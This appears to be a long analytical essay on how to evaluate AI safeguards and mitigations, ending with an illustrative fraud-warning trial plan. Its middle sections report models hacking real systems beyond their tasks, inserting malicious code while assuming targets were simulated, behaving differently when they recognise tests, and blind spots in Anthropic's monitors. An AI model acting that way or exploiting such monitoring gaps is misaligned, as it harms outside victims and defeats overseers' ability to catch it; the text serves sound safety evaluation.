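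If more capable models raise the rate of disasters, evidence accumulates faster, but only because the risk is higher. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 that a safeguard halves the rate always requires a period without a disaster in which about six would be expected if the safeguard were absent. Companies also replace their models and safeguards every few months, so the absence of a disaster in 2025 is poor evidence about the safeguards of 2026.

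### Smaller events with the same causes

A precursor is a less serious event that could have grown into the disaster or that happens for the same reasons. Precursors are more common than disasters, so counting them gives an answer sooner. Suppose we would expect 20 a year without a safeguard and 10 with one that halves the rate. One year with 10 precursors would favour the conclusion that the safeguard halves the rate, rather than does nothing, by more than 20 to 1. That is as much evidence as 60 years without a disaster would give.

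Judging a safeguard by how much it reduces precursors helps only if the precursors and the disaster share causes. Near misses on a runway are good precursors of collisions, but an airline can learn little from them about engine fires. If only a fifth of disasters would begin the way the precursors do, a safeguard that halves the precursors might prevent only a tenth of the disasters.

Several events in 2026 look like precursors of an AI agent doing serious damage by hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its usual cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, it went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations.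 With so few runs, the underlying rate could be from about 11% to 35%.

A model's willingness to attack outsiders to reach a goal would also matter in a real disaster. But the testers had given the model a hacking task and removed its safeguards, so the result is evidence of what the safeguards need to stop, not of how well they stop it.

The number of precursors found also depends on how hard people look. In July, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained in a letter that Anthropic had not fully answered whether these were the only ones. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found a fourth incident in August, in a set of transcripts the scan had missed.

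Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. The search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. This is much better evidence than the first scan, but a search that catches only half of all incidents would still find all four one time in 16, and Anthropic already knew what those four looked like.

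### Tests that a model may recognise

A company can also stage part of a disaster in safe conditions, as researchers do in uplift trials with harmless laboratory tasks. OpenAI combined this with precursors when it added new safeguards and replayed situations in which a model had misbehaved. The results of a staged test apply to real conditions only if the test resembles them in the ways that affect behaviour, and models increasingly detect the differences.

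In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal activity suggested that it was treating the situation as a test and letting this shape a substantive choice. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the forum user cheema (2026) criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behavior.

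How far tests understate a model's misbehaviour depends on which ones it recognises as tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the situations it believes are real and never in those it believes are tests. If it recognises 43% of tests, they will show a rate of about 1.1%, just over half the true rate. But scenarios about catastrophes may be the least believable. If the model recognises 95% of those, they will show a rate of 0.1%, a twentieth of the true rate.

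Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. AISI's researchers rebuilt their test as a simulation to investigate why Mythos 5 had tried to slip malicious code into software that real people used. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

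Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks it is in a simulation. That seems right, because a model that mistakes real victims for simulated ones is dangerous. Good behaviour is harder to interpret when the model recognised the test. Evaluators could estimate how much recognition affects behaviour by running each scenario in several versions, some much more realistic than others, and comparing the results.

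### When failures come together

Engineers who can't observe a whole disaster often estimate the probability of its parts. A fault tree starts with the disaster and works backwards to the failures that could cause it, showing which have to happen together and which would be enough alone. A residual-risk model then multiplies the number of attempts by the chance that an attempt gets past every safeguard and by the harm a successful attempt would do.

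Suppose a would-be bioterrorist has to get past a model's refusals, a classifier, a human reviewer and a supplier's checks on DNA orders, and that each layer stops 90% of attackers. If the layers fail independently, the chance of getting past all four is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000.

But an attacker who can get past one layer is more likely to get past the others. Suppose 5% of attackers are experts who get past each layer 80% of the time, and the rest get past each about 6.3% of the time. Every layer still stops 90% of attackers overall, so separate tests of the layers would give the same results as before. Yet about 1 attacker in 50 now gets past all four, which is 200 times the original estimate.

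Layers can also share a technical fault. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's classifiers failed to cover its contractors' conversations because a setting meant only for internal use switched off both the blocking and the logging. Multiplying the chance that the filter would fail by the chance that the logs would miss the failure would have badly underestimated the risk.

A fault tree can also lack a whole branch. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 did not consider the contractors' platforms as a source of risk. Once the company knew about the gap, it had a Claude model search the conversations, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

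This is reassuring about those eleven months, but Anthropic also concluded that it was now more likely to have other gaps it doesn't know about. A risk estimate that covers only known routes to disaster should be raised after a discovery like this, even if the gap did no harm.

Errors in the individual estimates also multiply. If each of five estimates could be off by a factor of two, the final answer could be off by a factor of 32. More careful calculation can't remove that uncertainty, but an analyst can report it and show how the answer changes if the layers fail together.

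Layered safeguards are less likely to share a fault if different organisations run them. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) describes nine measures that RAND, a research institute, recommends against AI-enabled biological attacks. They include restricting access to the most sensitive biological data, making materials harder to get, and preparing public health services well enough to make an attack less attractive. A bug at an AI company wouldn't disable a laboratory supplier's checks, although a skilled attacker might still get past both.

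### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. Its author states the main claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and gives the evidence and reasoning for each. A critic can then dispute a particular step instead of the whole conclusion.

Safety cases come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) of the most advanced models. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that AI developers would struggle to match the rigour of those industries, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

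Two months later, OpenAI had introduced safety cases, as its *Managing frontier AI risk* explains. The company now reviews a model before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release. It uses sealed test environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during staff use, and protections against misuse after public release.

These reviews are an improvement because they require OpenAI to justify going ahead. But an aircraft maker can run an engine until it breaks and consult decades of accident reports. A newly trained model has no accident record, so more of its developer's safety case has to rely on judgement.

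### From evidence to "low"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) comes close to a full safety case. In one part, Anthropic makes eight claims to support its conclusion that misaligned models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It counts a model as misaligned when the model does something that a reasonable, fully informed person would find unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable.

One of these claims concerns models used by Anthropic's own staff and threats that the company could still reverse. Anthropic concludes that it would be "likely" to prevent catastrophic harm in such cases. This conclusion excludes models quietly underperforming across many tasks, which Anthropic treats separately. The argument has four steps.

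| Step | Measurements that bear on it | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| A model would have to try many times | Records of milder misbehaviour | That a catastrophe couldn't follow from one or two attempts |
| Many attempts would happen where monitors look | The share of activity that each monitor covers | That the model wouldn't choose unmonitored places |
| Staff would detect at least one attempt | The monitors' recall on test cases | That real attempts resemble the test cases |
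| Staff would then stop the harm | Response times in smaller incidents | That they would understand the warning and still have time |

*Anthropic Risk Report*, by Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi), describes two monitors. One checks a 25% sample of the potentially consequential actions that models take through common coding tools. The other reviews a wider range of activity but sees only the model's side of it. A second stage reduces false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of the tests it also discarded most of the true alarms. Researchers then read around 50 cases a week.

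Repeated attempts could make up for these losses. If a researcher had a one in eight chance of noticing each attempt, 20 independent attempts would give a 93% chance of noticing at least one. But if the model always acted in the same blind spot, more attempts would not make detection more likely. The calculation for layers also assumes independence, and here that assumption affects the most important number in the argument.

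Anthropic acknowledges that a sufficiently aware model could predict some of the gaps in the monitoring system, and that there are simple ways to disable it. When staff asked models to guess the system's main weaknesses, the models didn't mention these. This result is reassuring only if the models weren't hiding what they knew.

An incident in April gives some support to the fourth step. Contractors had improperly obtained a key that let them use Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it learned only through an outside tip, after the key had worked for several weeks.

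The eight claims also depend on one another. The first is that models probably can't plan and carry out harmful actions without leaving evidence, and Anthropic concedes that many of the others would fail without it. Suppose a catastrophe requires three claims to be wrong, including the first, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. The chance that all three are wrong is 1 in 1,000 if they are independent, but 1 in 10 if the other two are wrong whenever the first is.

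Anthropic will need to check that first claim again for every new model. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, based on the institute's own testing, that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening.

Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in February. It attributed the change to incidents in cybersecurity tests, but added that its arguments probably still supported "very low". Senior staff had argued both ways. Mowshowitz would lean towards "medium", and points out that nobody has strictly defined these words. If "low" could mean either 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000, two people can accept the same evidence and still disagree about the rating.

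Outside reviewers can test the reasoning more easily than the facts behind it. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither. The reviewers for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers an earlier model, also saw other material. They found Anthropic's presentation of its evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places. Neither kind of review is likely to detect a classifier that has been left switched off.

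### What 76 experts thought

If nobody can observe the outcome, another option is to ask experts. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 76 experts on 27 measures that AI developers could take. The experts rated how far they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

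Depending on the risk, between 70% and 91% of respondents thought reporting safety incidents and sharing security information would be effective. The range was 62% to 87% for outside audits before release, and 51% to 84% for filtering a model's inputs and outputs. Filtering scored highest for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Only 46% thought training models to be harmless would be effective against those threats.

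The survey is a useful record of opinion in 2024, but it doesn't measure the effect of any mitigation. An expert who thinks audits would cut a risk by 5% and one who thinks they would cut it by 90% could both tick "agree". The researchers also told participants to assume that each measure would be legally required, well executed and overseen by competent regulators, so a high score doesn't apply to an audit that a company arranges voluntarily.

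The 76 experts' answers also aren't independent evidence, since the experts had probably read much of the same research and none had seen the disasters in question. Many heart doctors in the 1980s would have agreed that suppressing irregular heartbeats saved lives. Uuk and colleagues themselves call for empirical evidence on how well the measures work.

### Acting before there is proof

ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI that could have supported biological weapons* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic announced it had blocked several kinds of misuse, including research that "could have led to biological weapons". The words "could have" cover a wide range of probabilities. Blocking 100 such projects would prevent an average of 0.01 attacks if each project had a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending in one, but 10 attacks if each had a 1 in 10 chance. Nobody outside the company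 can tell which figure is closer to the truth, and the company may not know either.

People who act on such arguments say that waiting for better evidence would mean waiting for people to die. OpenAI announced stronger safeguards in August without waiting for a disaster. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the break-in at Hugging Face and preliminary signs that the company's next model might have critical hacking abilities. Steph Guerra, who led the RAND study, told Owens that most of the dangerous thresholds in biology had not yet been crossed, which is a reason to build defences now.

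The arithmetic can strongly support this side. If AI caused one attack every thousand years, each killing a million people, a safeguard that halved the rate would save an average of 500 lives a year. That could justify a great deal of inconvenience to biologists.

Sceptics reply that the same reasoning can justify almost anything. In *Possible Is Not Plausible*, Arnold and Mauroni (2026) argue that untested scenarios have repeatedly crowded out expertise on chemical and biological weapons. They point out that AI-enabled bioweapons now dominate the headlines while Russia is using a choking agent in Ukraine. They want policymakers to pay more attention to data on how states develop and use these weapons.

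Their argument is about where governments direct their attention, but it also applies to safeguards. If a quiet year shows that a safeguard works and an attack shows that the world needs more safeguards, no event could count against the safeguard. And if the true rate were one attack in a million years, the safeguard in the example would save one life every two years instead of 500 a year. Under either rate, the chance of a quiet decade is at least 99%, so experience can't show which is right.

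The best answer to Arnold and Mauroni is that data on past attacks describe people who could already make weapons. If AI's main effect is to give that ability to people who never had it, those data will look reassuring until it is too late. The best answer to OpenAI and RAND is that this argument justifies taking precautions but doesn't show that a particular precaution works. Restricting biological data could slow the search for cures, and would do so equally whether or not the restriction worked.

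Brand defended the NSA's phone records programme for its potential too, but that programme had a record of missed plots. A safeguard against a disaster that has never happened has no such record, so its sponsor should say in advance what would count as a failure. For example, a company could commit to replacing a biology filter if outside testers get complete answers past it more than twice in six months. It could also commit to loosening the filter if an uplift trial large enough to detect a dangerous effect shows that the unguarded model adds almost nothing to what people can do with other tools. The company could get either result within a year, even if nobody attempts an attack.

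## What should an evaluation plan for a mitigation contain?

A company can say in advance what would make it replace a biology filter, but it can't measure the filter's effect on attacks because it has no attacks to count. Fraud, however, is common enough for a company to study the harm directly. Evaluators of government programmes have planned studies like this for about fifty years, and they learned early to check first whether a study is worth starting.

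### Is the mitigation ready for an evaluation?

In the 1960s the US government launched large programmes in areas such as poverty, education and health care, then paid for evaluations that often found little effect. Trevisan and Huang (2003) explain in *Evaluability Assessment* that many programmes had goals nobody could measure, or activities with no apparent connection to their goals. In the 1970s Joseph Wholey and his colleagues at the Urban Institute, a research organisation, responded by developing evaluability assessment, a fairly cheap check done before any full study.

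In an evaluability assessment, the assessor asks whether the people responsible for a programme agree on its aims, whether its activities could plausibly achieve them, and whether an evaluator could get the necessary data. Public Health Ontario's *Focus on evaluability assessment* adds the condition that the intended users will act on the results.

Trevisan and Huang describe a scheme in Georgia that funded university research to promote economic growth. Universities saw it as a way to do more research, while businesses wanted products they could sell. Significant results took 7 to 15 years. An evaluator who counted new products after three years would probably have called the scheme a failure, and the universities could have replied that they had never aimed to make products.

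An evaluability assessment also leaves a written record of what each party wanted. Leviton, Khan and colleagues (2010), in *Evaluability Assessment to Improve Public Health Policies, Programs, and Practices*, draw on more than 100 of their own assessments. They say the record makes it harder for people to play "revisionist games" after a disappointing result, such as declaring the outcome measure irrelevant.

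Few of the early federal assessments led to a full evaluation. A sponsor could use an assessment to put off the evaluation indefinitely, so each assessment should end with either a start date for the evaluation or a list of what has to change first.

### Before deployment and afterwards

The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) sets out a framework for judging government programmes that use personal information, from identity checks at airports to searches of commercial databases. The council, which advised the US government on science, had reason to think a framework was necessary because its committee found "little evidence of any effective evaluation" of existing programmes that automatically searched databases for signs of terrorism.

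Under the framework, an agency has to do several things before it deploys a programme:

- State a clear purpose, and check whether a cheaper or less intrusive method would achieve it.
- Test the programme in stages, from simulations and laboratory tests to small field trials and then larger ones.
- Let outsiders do some of the testing, including realistic attacks that the programme's operators don't know are tests.
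- Show that the rate of false positives is acceptable, given what happens to the people the programme flags.
- Make someone responsible for finding and correcting mistakes.

The National Research Council also recommends starting at a small number of sites. After deployment, independent auditors would check the programme at least once a year, and the agency would report to Congress each year on how effective it is. The agency would also have to repeat the evaluation whenever it changed the programme or put it to a new use. Repeating evaluations would be demanding for AI companies, which replace their models every few months, but a filter that worked on one model may not work on the next.

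The framework doesn't set a minimum level of effectiveness for a programme, because that depends on the severity of the threat and the burden on the public. This is reasonable for a document that covers so many kinds of programme, but each sponsor still has to choose a number. The committee also admitted that little of its advice was new and that the government had largely failed to follow earlier versions.

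The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends a similar process for AI companies, in which they state what their safeguards must achieve, describe the safeguards, gather evidence, plan regular reassessments and explain why the evidence is sufficient. One of its sample requirements is that safeguards must prevent users from carrying out malicious cyber attacks with the model. A single successful attack would breach this requirement if taken literally. A requirement to reduce successful attacks by a fifth would be much easier to test.

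### A plan for a fraud warning

Suppose a company builds a monitor that looks for signs that someone is defrauding a chatbot user. For example, a user might paste in a message supposedly from a tax office and ask where to buy gift cards. The chatbot then displays a warning that tells the user not to pay and to phone their bank.

The aim is clear, and banks have the necessary data, but it's uncertain whether a warning would work. Jensen, Gerlings and Ferwerda (2024), in *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?*, found no significant effect when a Danish bank sent a warning to its customers. IPA's *Can Interactive Mobile Phone Games Help Consumers Detect and Prevent Fraud* reports a better result from a randomised trial in Uganda. A phone game in which people practised responding to scams reduced the share who lost money to fraud by 1.4 percentage points, to 5.7%. But Bird and Mazer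 (2026), in *Building Critical Capabilities to Combat Digital Financial Fraud*, report that text messages alone did not protect people who hadn't played.

A chatbot's warning has the advantage of appearing during the scam. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Using behavioural economics to understand and prevent APP fraud*, which covers scams where victims make the payment themselves, recommends prompting customers to reconsider and slowing the payment down. The idea is plausible enough to justify a trial, and because it may not work, it is reasonable to leave some users without the warning.

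The figures in the plan below are illustrative.

| Item | Plan |
|---|---|
| Aim | Reduce the number of users who lose money to fraud |
| Population | Adults who agreed in advance to take part and whom the monitor flags for the first time, except when a payment to a fraudster seems imminent |
| Treatment | A randomly chosen half see the warning |
| Baseline | The other half, for whom the monitor records the flag but shows nothing |
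| Primary outcome | Share of flagged users with a confirmed fraud loss within 30 days, expected to be 2% without the warning and 1.5% with it |
| Costs | Genuine payments that users cancel or miss, with a limit of one extra per 100 warned users |
| Subgroups | Women, people over 65 and previous fraud victims |
| Data source | Bank records, and a survey of both groups after 30 days |
| Analysis | A university team that receives the data directly and whose pay doesn't depend on the result |

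Users in an emergency are outside the trial and always get the warning. The chatbot answers everyone else's questions as usual, so if users in the unwarned group ask whether a message is a scam, it still tells them.

The analysts count every flagged user in the group the company assigned them to, whether or not they read the warning. People who read warnings carefully may be less likely to fall for scams anyway, so comparing only those people with the unwarned group would make the warning look too effective.

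The trial covers only people the monitor flags. If the monitor flags half of the users that fraudsters are targeting, and both halves face similar risks, a 25% reduction in losses among flagged users would reduce losses among all targeted users by only about 12.5%.

A loss counts as confirmed if the user made the payment after the flag and either the bank or a reviewer who doesn't know the user's group concludes it was fraud. Money the bank later recovers still counts. The survey is necessary because many victims never tell their bank. PYMNTS's *Scam Victims Stay Silent but Banks Pay the Price* cites an older pilot study in which only 15% of victims had notified their bank or card company.

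A warning can also change how many victims report fraud. In the Ugandan trial, reporting rose by 12.4 percentage points while losses fell. Suppose the chatbot's warning reduces true losses from 2% to 1.5% of users but raises the share of losses that victims report from 15% to 25%. Reported losses would then rise from 0.3% of users to 0.375%, and a successful warning would look harmful. Asking everyone in both groups the same questions reduces this problem.

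The warning has costs even when it works. If it reduces the loss rate from 2% to 1.5%, it prevents one loss per 200 warnings. With an average loss of $1,000, each warning saves $5, so it is worthwhile only if it costs the average recipient less than that. The plan allows at most one extra missed payment per 100 users. If each missed payment costs $100, that limit works out to $1 per warning.

Users might also become too suspicious. *Financial fraud in developing countries* describes an online experiment in Kenya in which common tips for spotting scams made people over-cautious without helping them tell scams from genuine messages. This was partly because genuine official messages often looked like scams.

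### How many users the trial needs

The company wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5%, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. The result is statistically significant if the observed difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. The observed difference has an 80% chance of being no more than 0.84 standard errors below the true one. The true difference therefore has to be 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84).

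If p1 and p2 are the two loss rates and n is the number of users in each group, the square of the standard error is [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)]/n. Setting p1 − p2 equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)².

With p1 = 0.02 and p2 = 0.015, this is 7.84 × 0.034375/0.000025, or about 10,800 users in each group. The analysts would expect about 216 losses in the unwarned group and 162 in the warned group.

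The required sample size depends heavily on the size of the effect. Detecting a fall from 2% to only 1.75% would take about 46,000 users in each group. If women made up half the sample, the trial would have only about a 51% chance of detecting the same fall among them. The game in Uganda seemed to help women more than average, so the results for women are worth publishing, but the company shouldn't base its decision on them.

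The company has to recruit many more participants than the 21,600 flagged users the trial needs. If the monitor flags one participant in 50, the company needs about 1.1 million participants, or about 1.35 million if it can't find out what happened to a fifth of the flagged users.

A company that introduces the warning region by region needs more flagged users still, because people in the same region have more in common. A criminal gang might target one city, or a local bank might start delaying suspicious payments. Each extra user from the same region therefore adds less information than a user from somewhere else. If m is the number of flagged users in each region and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two users in the same region, the company has to multiply the sample by

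1 + (m − 1)ρ.

If each region has 500 flagged users and outcomes within a region have a correlation of only 0.002, assigning the warning by region doubles the required sample to about 21,600 users per group, or 44 regions with the warning and 44 without. With more users per region, the company would need fewer regions, but at this correlation it would still need at least 22 per group.

### Deciding before the results

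Before the trial starts, the company should write down what it will do with each possible result. In this plan, the smallest worthwhile benefit is a fall of 0.5 percentage points. The examples assume that 2% of unwarned users lose money.

| 95% confidence interval for the fall in losses | Example, in percentage points | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely above zero, with costs within the limit | 0.5 (0.15 to 0.85) | Expand to all users |
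| Entirely above zero, with costs over the limit | 0.5 (0.15 to 0.85), but 2 extra missed payments per 100 users | Revise the warning and test it again |
| Entirely below 0.5 | 0.1 (−0.27 to 0.47) | Withdraw the warning |
| Includes both zero and 0.5 | 0.3 (−0.06 to 0.66) | Treat as inconclusive and run one larger trial |

An inconclusive result doesn't show that the warning succeeded or that warnings are useless. In the example, the warning might be preventing a third of losses or slightly increasing them. Even if the true fall is exactly 0.5 points, the trial has a 20% chance of missing it. If the warning has no effect, the company has about a 75% chance of withdrawing it under the rule.

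The larger trial should use new users, and the company should analyze its results separately from those of the first trial. Adding users to the first trial and retesting until the result becomes significant would make a false positive more likely. Doubling the sample and testing again at the 5% level, for example, would raise the chance from 5% to about 8%.

An outside committee should also review the results once, halfway through the trial. It would stop the trial early if the difference exceeded three standard errors, or about 41 fewer losses among the first 5,400 warned users than among the first 5,400 unwarned users. If the warning works as hoped and the trial runs to the end, about 54 people in the unwarned group will lose money that the warning would have saved. The company should tell participants about this risk before they agree to take part.

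### Holding the company to its plan

Preregistration means putting a dated plan in a public registry before the study begins. The entry for this trial would include the primary outcome, the sample size, the method of analysis and the decision rule. The company could keep the monitor's warning signs secret, since readers don't need them to check whether the monitor changed the outcome. The company could also amend the plan, as long as it dates and explains each change.

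For instance, researchers at Ireland's central bank and Trinity College Dublin registered *Experimental evidence on Educational Tips and Warnings within a Digital Payment App*, a trial of fraud warnings shown just before customers confirm a payment. The trial uses a simulated banking app, so it can measure whether people stop a pretend payment but not whether they lose less of their own money to fraud.

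Registration works only if somebody compares the finished study with the plan. Fiala and co-authors did this for an experiment on loans to women who run businesses. They found that the published variables and methods contradicted the preregistration, that the paper didn't acknowledge this, and that the differences meaningfully affected its main findings. They also found evidence that most participants had not been assigned to groups the way the paper described.

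Independent analysts need the raw data, including the record of who was assigned to which group and when. If they receive only the company's summary tables, they can't tell whether the company left out some users. Banks should send their records directly to the analysts, with names removed.

The contract should also let the analysts publish whatever they find within a fixed period, such as six months. The company could ask them to remove personal data or details that would help fraudsters, but it couldn't veto the results. If 40 companies test useless warnings, on average one will get a significant favourable result by luck. If only that company publishes, the public record will contain one success and no failures.

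The Danish study is a good precedent. The bank kept some figures confidential, including the distribution of losses, but Jensen and colleagues could still publish their finding that the bank's message had no detectable effect.

### When sponsors want different things

A bank might want the warning to reduce losses, the police might want more victims to come forward, and the AI company might want users to trust its product. If each tests its own outcome at the 5% level and the outcomes are independent, a useless warning has about a 14% chance of appearing to affect at least one of them.

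The sponsors can avoid this by ranking the outcomes in advance. The analysts test whether losses fell, then whether more victims reported fraud, and then trust, stopping at the first result that isn't significant. This keeps the overall chance of a false positive at 5% without a larger sample. They still publish all three estimates, but if the first result isn't significant, they can't use a later one to call the trial a success.

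If the sponsors can't agree on a ranking, they can divide the 5% equally among the three outcomes. They would then need about 14,400 users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the fall in losses. The sponsors also have to agree on which direction of change counts as success. If the police regard more reports as good news and the company regards them as bad publicity, the plan should record the disagreement before either side sees the figures. Leviton and colleagues note that a programme may not be ready for evaluation if such disagreements persist.

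### When nobody recorded a baseline

Companies often launch a safeguard first and ask whether it works later. The Danish bank did this in September 2020, when it sent its warning to customers over 40. Jensen and colleagues reconstructed a baseline from the bank's records. They collected 247 fraud cases from the six months before the warning and the six months after it, and a sample of 1,200 other customers. They used difference-in-differences to compare customers who got the warning with those who didn't. The two age groups had followed roughly similar trends beforehand.

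They also compared customers on either side of the age limit, but found only 37 fraud cases among them. If there were equal numbers of warned and unwarned customers, the warning would have had to cut fraud by roughly half for the result to be clearly distinguishable from chance. The study is therefore good evidence against a very large effect, but it can't rule out a modest one.

An AI company could run its new monitor on stored conversations from before the launch to find users who would have seen the warning. Suppose 2.4% of them lost money within 30 days, compared with 1.8% of users flagged after the launch, an apparent fall of 0.6 percentage points. If the share of similar bank customers who lost money without using the chatbot fell by a tenth over the same period, the expected rate without the warning would be 2.16%, and the estimated effect would be 0.36 points.

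The company should say which way this estimate is likely to be wrong. If it launched the warning during a surge in scams, the estimate probably overstates the benefit because of regression to the mean. If victims became more willing to report losses after the launch, the estimate probably understates it. The company should also say how large the bias would have to be to change the conclusion. Here, the effect would disappear if losses would have fallen by a quarter without the warning. Readers can judge whether that is plausible, given that losses elsewhere fell by only a tenth. For the next version of the warning, the company can record a proper baseline from the start.

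### When a trial would be unethical

If the monitor is almost certain that a user is about to send their savings to a criminal, withholding the warning would be wrong. The company can instead warn all such users and randomise something else, such as whether the chatbot also offers to connect them to their bank. This shows which version prevents more losses, but not how much either prevents compared with no warning.

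A company can also stage the harm. Jensen and colleagues describe a study in which volunteers phoned 895 past fraud victims, either to warn them or to ask about television, then called back two or four weeks later with a mock fraud. The warnings made people less likely to fall for it. But the Danish bank's message had no detectable effect on real fraud, so success against a staged scam may not mean fewer real losses. A staged scam also needs its own ethical review, because it deceives people who may already have been defrauded.

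A company can't test a safeguard against biological weapons by withholding it or waiting for the outcome. It can estimate the remaining risk with a risk model, then change one assumption at a time to see which affects the estimate most, which the Frontier Model Forum calls sensitivity analysis. Suppose the estimated reduction in risk is 10% if most people find a substitute after a refusal and 80% if few do, but hardly changes when the filter's recall rises from 95% to 99%. The company would then learn little from another month of jailbreak tests and should instead spend the money on an uplift trial that includes rival AI models.
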